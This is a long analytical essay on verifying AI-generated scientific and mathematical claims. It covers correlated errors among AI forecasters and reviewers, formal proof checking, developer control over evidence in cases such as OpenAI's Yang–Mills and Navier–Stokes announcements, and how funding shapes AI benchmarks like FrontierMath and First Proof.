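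The highest correlations seem to come from forecasting, but they are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The events had already been decided, some as early as 2019, so the models might have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were right and extremely confident. The average correlation was 0.77 with these questions and 0.78 without them, so leaks do not seem to explain the high correlations.

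The way Spiro measures error is a bigger problem. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasts of one event share its outcome, so their errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two people forecast each one by picking a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome has variance 1/4 and each random number has variance 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

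(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two random number generators would therefore score almost as high as the three models, so the correlation alone does not support Spiro's conclusion that the models act as "a single oracle with noise." Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing newer models' forecasts directly with one another. On 113 questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4's were more distinctive. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five models tested, but leaving it out of the best combination reduced accuracy the most. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The sample is small, and Aitchison and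 colleagues treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact scores.

Nobody has fully explained why models from different developers err together. Begin and colleagues blame preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns to give the kind of answer that people or other models have rated highly. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80, but that shows only that the model became more consistent with itself. When Hossain and colleagues gave three different small models a related kind of training, the correlation among them fell slightly.

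Gaps in shared data can also cause checkers to make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that in some cases, models trained on one dataset cannot avoid failing together unless they get more data. For example, if one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of a disease, a random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample could then miss the disease in the same patients.

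### When the questions are hard

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether such results show that models agree too much. "Too much" implies a comparison with how much independent models would agree, and researchers have to choose that baseline. Suppose two students each get 80% of an exam right. A simple baseline predicts that both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. But if a fifth of the questions cover a chapter the class never reached, both students may get exactly those wrong, so their results match perfectly even though neither copied from the other.

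Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers). They used a model from educational testing that estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement on the 14,042 questions shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. If all of them fail on the same questions, those questions will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, and the correlation among them emerged only when the researchers added other developers' models. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement. However, they find some monoculture in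 a second, more varied dataset, where models cluster by developer rather than by what they are good at.

Estimating difficulty from a separate source helps with this problem. Hossain and colleagues estimated it from the performance of weaker open models, and accounting for it barely changed the average correlation between leading models, from 0.465 to 0.467. Kohli used disagreement among people, which explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Both results suggest that the leading models share more than a general difficulty with hard questions. But neither result is conclusive, because the questions that are hard for a leading model may not be hard for a weak model or a person.

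For someone deciding whether to believe a panel, the choice of baseline matters less than it may seem. In the earlier example, the five checkers who find a third of claims hard are independent once we know which claims those are. A baseline that accounted for difficulty would show no excess agreement among them, but their majority would still be right only 77% of the time. The reason for the agreement matters more for choosing a remedy. If shared training caused the error, a checker with different training may catch it. If the claims are hard for everyone who reasons about them, the panel may need a measurement rather than another checker.

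### Referees who ask the same model

People can also lose their independence by consulting the same AI system. Suppose three referees are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority verdict is then right 90% of the time. Now suppose they all consult one model, which is also right 80% of the time, and each referee adopts its verdict on half of the papers. Each referee is still right 80% of the time, but the majority verdict is right only 85% of the time.

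A better model helps the majority only slightly. If the model is right 90% of the time, each referee improves to 85%, but the majority improves only from 90% without the model to 91% with it. When the model is wrong, the majority is right 35% of the time. This matters most when the same model wrote the paper, because any mistakes left in it are likely to be ones that the model does not notice, and those are the cases where the three referees do worst.

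Referees already use AI a lot. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in late 2025 that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Detectors make mistakes, and they cannot show whether a referee asked a chatbot what to think of a paper before writing the review themselves.

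*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares the scores that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and human referees gave to 60 conference submissions. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human referees. The models may share a bias, or they may be better at recognising good papers. If models and people were all judging the same underlying quality, with different amounts of noise, the correlation between a model and a person should be about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.15. The models may therefore also respond to something that people do not, but 60 papers are too few to be confident.

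*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 separate points from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers had a higher share of points that were correct, significant and well supported than the top-rated human referee did. But they made more factual errors, and their points overlapped with one another far more than human referees' points did. An editor who replaced three human referees with three AI reviewers might get better individual reviews but find fewer of a paper's different problems.

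However, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests several systems on astrophysics papers with planted errors and reports that systems with similar overall success rates often caught different errors. Correlations between the systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. This is encouraging for journals that use AI to look for mistakes, because an editor can examine any error that a single system reports, without needing a majority vote. OSVerify similarly rejects a proof if one proposed error holds up.

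There is also some evidence that skilled people do not simply absorb a model's views. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but no more than expected if the forecasters were learning the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, and less than a tired referee has when reviewing a paper outside their speciality.

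### Scientific monocultures

A farmer who plants one variety of wheat in every field may get a good harvest for years and then lose everything to one disease. Researchers use "monoculture" for the similar risk when many people or organisations rely on the same method or model. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply the idea to science. They argue that AI could narrow science in two ways:

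- A monoculture of knowing arises when scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. They may then believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that the tools can test.
- A monoculture of knowers arises when one standpoint replaces many. Scientists may treat an AI system as having no standpoint, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

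Messeri and Crockett discuss proposals to use AI as an "Arbiter" to help review papers or predict which findings will replicate. Supporters hope this will save time and remove human bias. The risk is that every paper is then judged by the same standards, including any mistaken ones. Human referees have biases too, but not all the same ones, and an author whom one journal rejects can try another. If both journals use the same model, the second review may add little to the first.

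Checkers can also all overlook the same question. Measuring correlated errors won't reveal this, because researchers can measure them only on questions somebody has thought to ask. Suppose a study uses a questionnaire to measure loneliness in two countries. Five AI reviewers might all check the statistics correctly, but none might ask whether the questions mean the same thing in both languages. The paper could then be wrong even if their verdicts on the statistics were independent. The 82-paper study gives this worry some support, since it found that AI reviewers had a limited grasp of the conventions of particular subfields.

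Messeri and Crockett argue that AI could narrow science, but they do not measure whether it has. Human communities can also become monocultures without AI, as the doctors who agreed about ulcers did. An AI system might widen a debate by suggesting a hypothesis from another field. Whether it does probably depends on how scientists use it. A system that proposes ideas for people to test can add variety, but one that decides which papers journals publish is more likely to reduce it.

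### Programs written separately

The separately written programs that checked the Riemann proof also agreed with one another, but their agreement does not necessarily count for more, because writing programs separately does not by itself make their failures independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, all written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The usual explanation, as *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes it, is that some inputs are hard for all programmers, even when they work separately.

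Proof checkers have several advantages over a panel of AI judges. The rules of the formal language settle which steps are valid, so a checker does not have to weigh competing considerations. If one checker rejects a proof, mathematicians investigate instead of taking a majority vote, so a false proof gets through only if every checker has a fault that lets it pass. Two checkers written in different programming languages might both mishandle the same obscure rule, but the false proof would also have to rely on that error. A language model, by contrast, can get an ordinary question wrong because a false answer sounds plausible, and other language models are likely to accept that answer too.

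The separate checkers still share the same inputs, above all the formal statement of the theorem. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same weakness in software written by AI agents. If an agent misunderstands what a program should do, it may write both the program and its tests to fit the misunderstanding, so the program passes every test but is still wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the misunderstanding from the first one's code or notes.

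*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* gives an extreme example from a project that analysed a catalogue of satellites. Two procedures meant to check each other both used the same table to interpret the catalogue's status codes. They could never disagree about what a code meant, so their agreement was no evidence that the table was right. A second pass through the data, which included checking the catalogue's own page of definitions, revealed the errors. A number theorist who reads the definition of the zeta function in Lean's library makes the same kind of check, and running another kernel cannot replace it.

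## When the developer holds the evidence and chooses the checkers

Checkers who work separately may still depend on one company for all their evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a group of physicists to examine an unpublished proof written by an unreleased model. For about two weeks, everyone else had only the company's announcement to rely on.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, as Mint explains, but mathematicians also wanted a proof that the theory is well defined without simplifying approximations. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this proof part of a Millennium Prize problem. A full solution must also prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

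On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, but not that it has a mass gap. The company said it had had a written proof since September and waited for the Lean version before announcing it. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form and lead an independent group. Gross recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of the Simons Center at Stony Brook.

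OpenAI announced results in mathematics and computer science on the same day and published the model's output for both. It left the release of the physics material to Gross's group, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The group decided to keep the material private until they had checked it.

| Period | What outsiders could examine | What the committee had said |
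|---|---|---|
| 26 October to 10 November | OpenAI's announcement | It wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it |
| From about 10 November | About a million lines of Lean code, with the committee's validation and assessment | The model had proved that the theory exists |
| From late November | The 1,147-page written proof as well | It had checked the claim before distributing it because it thought this was its responsibility |

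Before giving its verdict on 10 November, the committee checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, a check the kernel cannot do. The members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They could still accept the theorem, but their acceptance gives little support to the written argument. The Navier–Stokes case had already shown that a written proof and its supposed Lean version can differ.

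The committee also complained in its paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the human work it rests on. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that with "ten Balabans" the problem would have been solved by the 1990s. OpenAI had made its expert groups responsible for ensuring that the results credited earlier researchers, so the committee was partly describing work that OpenAI had left it to do. Other specialists could not help trace the proof's sources while the text was private.

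### Whether the theorem answers the prize question

Peter Woit of Columbia University, who blogs about physics and mathematics, objected to OpenAI's description of the result. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (Woit, 2026), he argues that the model proved only "weak existence", which the official problem statement excludes.

Mathematicians typically try to construct such a theory by replacing space and time with a finite grid. They then make the grid finer and larger and look for a limit. A compactness argument shows that some selection of these approximations has a limit, without showing what the limit is or that it is the only one. A sequence of numbers can behave in the same way:

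−2, 1.5, −1.33, 1.25, −1.2, …

The *n*th number is (−1)ⁿ(1 + 1/*n*). All the numbers lie between −2 and 2, which guarantees that some selection of them approaches a limit. But the even-numbered terms approach 1 and the odd-numbered terms approach −1, so someone who knows only that a limit exists knows little about it.

*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official problem statement, excludes arguments of this kind unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the axioms that a quantum field theory should satisfy. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper accompanying the proof acknowledges that it does not show that the infinite-volume limit is unique. This supports part of Woit's description.

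However, Jaffe co-wrote the exclusion and sat on the committee that accepted the result, so it is hard to believe he overlooked the exclusion. Witten, his co-author, called the proof a "very important milestone". The theorem itself is proved, so the disagreement is about which properties it establishes and whether they are enough for the prize. Specialists can settle much of this by reading the formal statement, which they could not do before 10 November.

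### Competence, criticism and independence

Critics complained that Jaffe was the only member who specialised in constructing field theories rigorously. They had a fair point, since a Nobel Prize in theoretical physics does not show that its holder can judge a formal statement in Lean. But they overlooked Douglas's recent work. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used Lean to construct a much simpler theory, in which particles do not interact, and proved that it satisfies a standard list of axioms that Jaffe had helped devise. Together, Jaffe and Douglas were well suited to comparing the code with the problem. The group was less well equipped to digest 1,147 pages quickly, and said it had not done so.

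The committee did worse on openness to criticism, at least at first. It said that OpenAI had approached it with an important claim it had neither expected nor asked for, so it thought it should check the claim before distributing it. A reader of Woit's blog, commenting on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Woit, 2026), compared this to a repository that posts the title and abstract of an extraordinary paper but withholds the paper. The comparison is apt because, although holding back an unchecked claim is ordinary caution, OpenAI had already publicised this one, and the committee could hold back only the evidence.

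The delay mattered most for OpenAI's further claim that its model had constructed a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. When Woit saw the manuscript in late November, he pointed out that this construction has no Higgs field, which in the Standard Model gives many particles their mass. He called OpenAI's description fraudulent. Whether or not that word is justified, the missing field is a serious objection to the description, and for a month outsiders had no way to discover it. Woit described the committee's assessments of this claim as highly incomplete. The committee's verdict of 10 November had covered only pure Yang–Mills theory, though someone who read only the headlines might have thought it covered the whole announcement.

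The committee eventually responded to its critics, mentioning "a good deal of controversy" when it released the rest of the material. Withholding the original explanation no longer achieved much, because other groups had begun using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof within hours of receiving the Lean code.

The committee's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI chose the chair and controlled what the members saw. The members would get credit for any explanations they wrote, so they stood to gain if the result proved important, and their private access gave them a head start. But they publicly criticised the proof's treatment of earlier work and admitted how little of the proof they understood. A group that only wanted to please OpenAI would probably have done neither.

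A developer's choice of checkers matters more when their opinions are the only evidence. The expert in the earlier example endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so an endorsement raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. But a developer could privately ask three such experts, whose mistakes are independent, and mention only one who agrees. The chance that at least one endorses the claim is 99% if it is true and 49% if it is false. The published endorsement should then make the novice only 67% confident, or 53% if the developer asked ten experts.

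Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. The public knew who was on the committee before it gave its verdict, so people would have noticed a refusal to endorse the proof. Once the Lean code was public, people who distrusted all five members could repeat the check themselves.

### Models that outsiders cannot run

The committee could examine the model's proof, but that did not give it access to the model itself. The Navier–Stokes proof also came from an internal model, which OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Outsiders can therefore learn little from an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra about how often the internal model is wrong.

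A test of a public model shows the kind of checking outsiders lose when the developer holds the evidence. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes how Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 problems that other physicists had solved but never published. By their first count, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. They then showed the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response attributed the disagreements to subtle errors in the human solutions, which turned out to be correct and raised the count to 49 out of 50.

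Raju and his colleague chose the questions, saw every failure and could ask the model about disputed answers. They also learned how uncertain the result was, since one failure in 50 is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 10%. If the model had been internal, they would have needed its developer's help with each of these steps.

Failed attempts are the easiest thing for a developer to leave out. After the first round of First Proof, the test using mathematicians' unpublished results, OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts to submit. In the summer, the company announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success (Willison,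 2026). If it had attempted 500 problems at that price to solve those ten, each solution would have cost up to $100,000, and the model would have failed 98% of the time.

OpenAI sometimes publishes such figures. When one of its models disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on the problem with different amounts of computing. It also disclosed how many problems it had attempted for its October release. These figures are informative, but outsiders have to take the company's word for them.

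A formally proved theorem is true however many other attempts failed, but for other claims the number of failures matters a great deal. Suppose a developer has 20 forecasting systems, all of which guess at random, and tries each on ten yes-or-no questions. Each system has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, but if the systems guess independently, there is a 68% chance that at least one will. A developer that published only the best result could make a useless system look skilful, even if every forecast it published was genuine.

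Outsiders also often lack information about how people used the model. In March, a physicist looked into a particle physics formula that an internal OpenAI model had helped simplify and prove. 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026) reports that neither the paper on the formula nor the press release answered most of the physicist's questions.

*A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) borrows a standard from experimental science. Anyone who announces a proof found by AI would have to explain which systems and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. One reader objected that a computer-checked proof is already easier to reproduce than most mathematics, and that nobody requires a human mathematician to reproduce the moment an idea came to them. Another observed that outsiders cannot rebuild a particle collider either.

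The first objection is right about whether a theorem is true, but Woit was mainly asking how mathematicians can learn to use the tools and settle who deserves credit. The comparison with the collider helps the developers less, because two separate teams using different detectors found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012, so physicists did not have to rely on one team's account of its own instrument.

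### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians had begun to organise before either announcement. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, calls for action on the challenges AI poses to mathematical research. It grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The London Mathematical Society lists the reliability of automatically generated results and the attribution of credit among its concerns.

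The participants modelled the declaration on earlier documents about open science and data management, according to Scientific American. Jim Portegies of the Eindhoven University of Technology told the magazine that technology companies often keep key details private. He gave the example of Google DeepMind, which announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. The declaration cannot make a company open its records, but it can set expectations that journals and universities might later enforce.

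After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the result as a milestone but called the model's inaccessibility "a major problem" for open science. The new Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, also began advising OpenAI.

AGMAI recommended that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports AGMAI's concern that the practice could create a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of the rest of the field. AGMAI also recommended that companies that continue anyway disclose how they obtained their results.

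OpenAI consults AGMAI about how to release AI-generated mathematics, but the group can only advise, usually after the company has chosen the problem and run the model. In October, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, all from an internal model, and cited its consultations with AGMAI. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice. AGMAI called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material, but Gross's committee kept the written proof private for several more weeks.

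A ban on internal models would improve fairness more than it would help outsiders check claims. If OpenAI had waited until the public could use its model, the Navier–Stokes proof would have been no easier to verify in Lean. Publishing a complete list of attempts, with dates and prompts, would help more, because outsiders could calculate a success rate and see how much guidance people had given the model. They would still have to trust that the list was complete, unless somebody from outside the company had watched the work.

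### The Buckmaster dispute

Such a record might also have settled the argument over the Navier–Stokes equations. On 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a breakthrough on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress during the preceding week and adopted the same method.

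The two sides agree on some of this. According to its paper, OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that it later realised was connected to Alpöge. At a press briefing, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's. He accepted that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, but denied that their work had influenced it. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," he said.

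The similarity is weak evidence of copying. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach, and the European Mathematical Society notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work. Two teams that started from that approach could easily have reached similar proofs. The rumour may still have helped OpenAI without revealing any mathematics, since news that a famous problem is about to be solved is a good reason to spend money on it. Woit mentions an estimate that OpenAI's effort cost more than $10 million.

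Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's Codex while working on their drafts. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data. Bubeck's statement rules out its use in prompts. To confirm that none of it was used to train the model, an outsider would need to inspect records that only OpenAI holds.

Axios called this a core question of trust for AI-assisted science, because researchers need to know whether they can safely use a company's tools on unpublished discoveries. Some physicists have become more careful. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin told Understanding AI that people with a big idea now have to be "much more guarded". In a New York Times article reprinted by 聯合新聞網 as *AI已顛覆數學界 下一個會是物理學嗎*, the astrophysicist Janna Levin gave few details of her current research in case somebody prompted a model and published first.

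Karch and Levin were worried about anyone with a good public model, so giving everybody equal access would not reassure them. The developers' advantage seems to have caused a different fear at a physics workshop in Santa Barbara in October. *Getting Access* (Woit, 2026) reports that the organisers restricted some panels to academics because many participants thought that people connected to the developers would take their ideas and exploit them with better models, though Woit heard about these fears second-hand. All six organisers were working for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Conference at KITP* (Woit, 2026).

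These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured whether researchers share less than they used to. But physicists posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Levin wants the date on her work to show that she finished it before AI could have done it. Researchers may therefore publish sooner and discuss their work less beforehand, which would give colleagues fewer chances to catch mistakes before a paper appears.

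### What outsiders can check without the model

The strongest argument against worrying about a developer's control over evidence and checkers starts with formal proofs. A published Lean proof is either valid or invalid, even if the developer keeps its model secret, chooses friendly checkers and hides its failures. Mathematicians confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day or so, without needing Anthropic's permission or its model.

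Outsiders have also formalised results themselves. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) cites several examples. Contributors to AxiomMath formalised one result from OpenAI's October release, and others produced Lean proofs of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Some of this work appeared within weeks, so if a developer publishes only a written proof, someone else may soon test it.

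Rival developers strengthen the case because they have the money and computing power to check a large claim, and they gain customers and prestige when a competitor's claim fails. A company that expects this scrutiny has a reason to be careful. Rivals also sometimes work on the same problems. While OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was still private, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Ethan Sussman were posting their own attempts to construct the theory.

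Rival developers may not spend their resources on checking each other's claims. When OpenAI heard that Anthropic might have solved a Millennium Prize problem, it tried to solve one itself. Developers also cannot run each other's internal models, and they would gain little from exposing a weakness that their own products share. A rival's criticism is most useful when it includes something that other people can test, such as a counterexample or an invalid step. If a rival says only that another company's system is unreliable, readers have to decide which of two interested parties to believe.

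| Claim | What outsiders need in order to check it | How much the developer's control matters |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true, and has a formal proof | The Lean code | Very little, once the code is public |
| A key deciphers a letter, or an attack breaks a cipher | The key or the attack | Very little |
| A long written proof is correct | The text, and specialists with time to read it or formalise it | Little after publication |
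| A result is new and credits the right people | The text, the earlier literature and sometimes dated records | A great deal if there is a dispute |
| A system is right 95% of the time | The system, or every answer it gave to questions that outsiders chose | A great deal |
| A model worked without human guidance | Complete records of how people used it | Almost completely |

The argument from formal proof therefore covers only part of what developers claim, and does not yet cover much of the mathematics in OpenAI's October release. *What the Machine Invented* records a result about electrons in atoms that has no Lean proof, though companion results do, and a result about fluid flows for which only some lemmas have Lean proofs. Outside mathematics, formal proof is seldom available. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Head Topics that the Yang–Mills problem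 suited AI because the target was fixed and a computer could verify the answer line by line. He does not expect the search for a quantum theory of gravity to be like that, since physicists would first have to choose the right principles.

Answers to everyday questions are in some ways easier to check than discoveries. A chatbot that people ask about an irregular heartbeat is open to the public, so doctors can ask it the same question a thousand times and count the dangerous answers. They have to start again when the developer replaces the model.

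## Who pays and employs the checkers

Doctors who ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times need somebody to pay for their time. If the developer pays, its money can affect the verdict even if every doctor marks every answer honestly:

- The developer can fund a study of common complaints, which its chatbot handles well, and leave rare emergencies unstudied.
- It can give early access to hospitals it has worked with before, and to nobody else.
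- It can publish the studies that went well and keep quiet about the rest.
- The doctors may hope for a job or another contract, and may word their criticism more gently as a result.

### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how much sponsorship matters. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The data on side effects were too uncertain to show a difference.

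Careless research does not seem to explain the gap. By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were about as sound as the others, and they were better at concealing which patients received which treatment. Some of the bias probably comes from choices those standards do not cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. Wording also contributes to the gap, because the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. But companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they have good reason to expect to work, and that part of the gap would not be bias.

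If sponsored studies favour drugs 1.34 times as often as independent ones, their favourable conclusions can be considerably weaker evidence that a drug works. Suppose half of new drugs work, and independent studies favour 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable conclusion from an independent study then raises a reader's confidence in a drug from 50% to 80%. If sponsorship raised the two rates to 90% and 44%, which gives the ratio of 1.34, a favourable conclusion from a sponsored study would raise confidence to only 67%.

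An AI developer that compares its new model with a competitor's can give the competitor's less computing time, much as a drug company can test a rival's drug at a low dose. But drug companies face a stronger outside check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that US drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund the government's review of their trials, while the regulator still decides whether a drug is safe. Developers of most general-purpose AI models make that decision themselves.

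An AI test is easier to repeat than a drug trial, at least when the model is public, so outsiders may find a biased result sooner. But they also have less time, since leading developers release a new model about every two months. Nobody seems to have compared enough AI evaluations to calculate a figure like 1.34, and the figure for drug trials should not be applied to them.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI paid for it. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until the end of 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and used FrontierMath to advertise it. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the problems.

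In January 2025, after public criticism, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It said it would set aside 50 problems and give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other problems than on those 50, outsiders would have reason to suspect it had been trained on the solutions.

This comparison can detect only large differences. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone will often make its scores on 50 problems and on another 250 differ by several points, and only a gap of about 13 points would be convincing. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, since it has the questions.

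Nothing Branford and Kraft report shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, so their claim that behaviour like this invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation goes too far. In April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, when OpenAI had announced more than 25%. This shows that Epoch AI was willing to publish a result its funder would not have liked. The gap is not evidence of cheating, because the two tests used different versions of the model and probably different amounts of computing.

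Even fully secret test questions do not guarantee a useful score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which developers compete on 13 tests. Keeping the questions private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. The simulation is only a source of hypotheses because its designers had to invent the users' needs.

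### Why developers end up paying

Few people can write questions that the best models still get wrong. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that such questions become more expensive as models improve, and that too few organisations will pay for them. A good test helps buyers, regulators and rival developers, most of whom do not help pay for it.

A simple version of their model shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose spending *I* on a test gives society a benefit worth 20√*I*. Extra spending is worth its cost until the benefit from one more unit, 10/√*I*, falls to 1, so the best amount is 100. If the test's maker can collect only 30% of the benefit, it stops when 3/√*I* = 1 and spends 9, less than a tenth of the best amount.

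A developer can gain more than most from a respected test because a high score helps sell its product. But it gains little from a test its product fails, so it has a reason to prefer tests it expects to do well on. Esposito and Zhang recommend sustained public or quasi-public funding, with the questions kept secret and the procedures published.

### First Proof's rules

First Proof, the experiment in which referees graded AI solutions to unpublished problems, also took developers' money. Abouzaid and colleagues asked companies whose systems they were considering for unrestricted donations, and received them from Anthropic and OpenAI. Funding from Google.org was pending in June 2026. They published these rules:

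- The donations go towards creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for each referee. They do not pay the editors or directors.
- The organisers seek separate money from foundations to test non-commercial systems.
- Mathematicians who contribute problems must not work or consult for AI companies while they take part. For the second batch, they had to promise this for March to September 2026.
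- First Proof publishes the solutions, referee reports and logs.
- The First Proof Foundation, a non-profit, publishes full reports of its spending.

The organisers also protected the problems from the companies. When they tried candidate problems on public models, they used only services whose providers promised not to retain the data. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at this stage because it was not available on those terms.

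These rules are much better than FrontierMath's original arrangement. A donor cannot see the answers in advance, and the referees do not know which company's system they are marking. But the published employment rule covers the problem writers and does not mention the 30 referees. It also had an end date, so a contributor could look for a job with a developer that October. A company cannot attach conditions to an "unrestricted" donation, but it can decline to give another.

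### Who pays for Lean

Lean FRO, which maintains Lean, the proof checker used for the Riemann hypothesis, also depends on donations. Its *About* page lists among its supporters the Sloan Foundation, Simons Foundation International and Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets. In 2025, Gerko gave $5 million to Lean's developers and another $5 million to start the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the shared library of definitions and theorems. XTX Markets also backs a fund that supports First Proof, so several checkers of AI-written mathematics partly rely on one donor's money.

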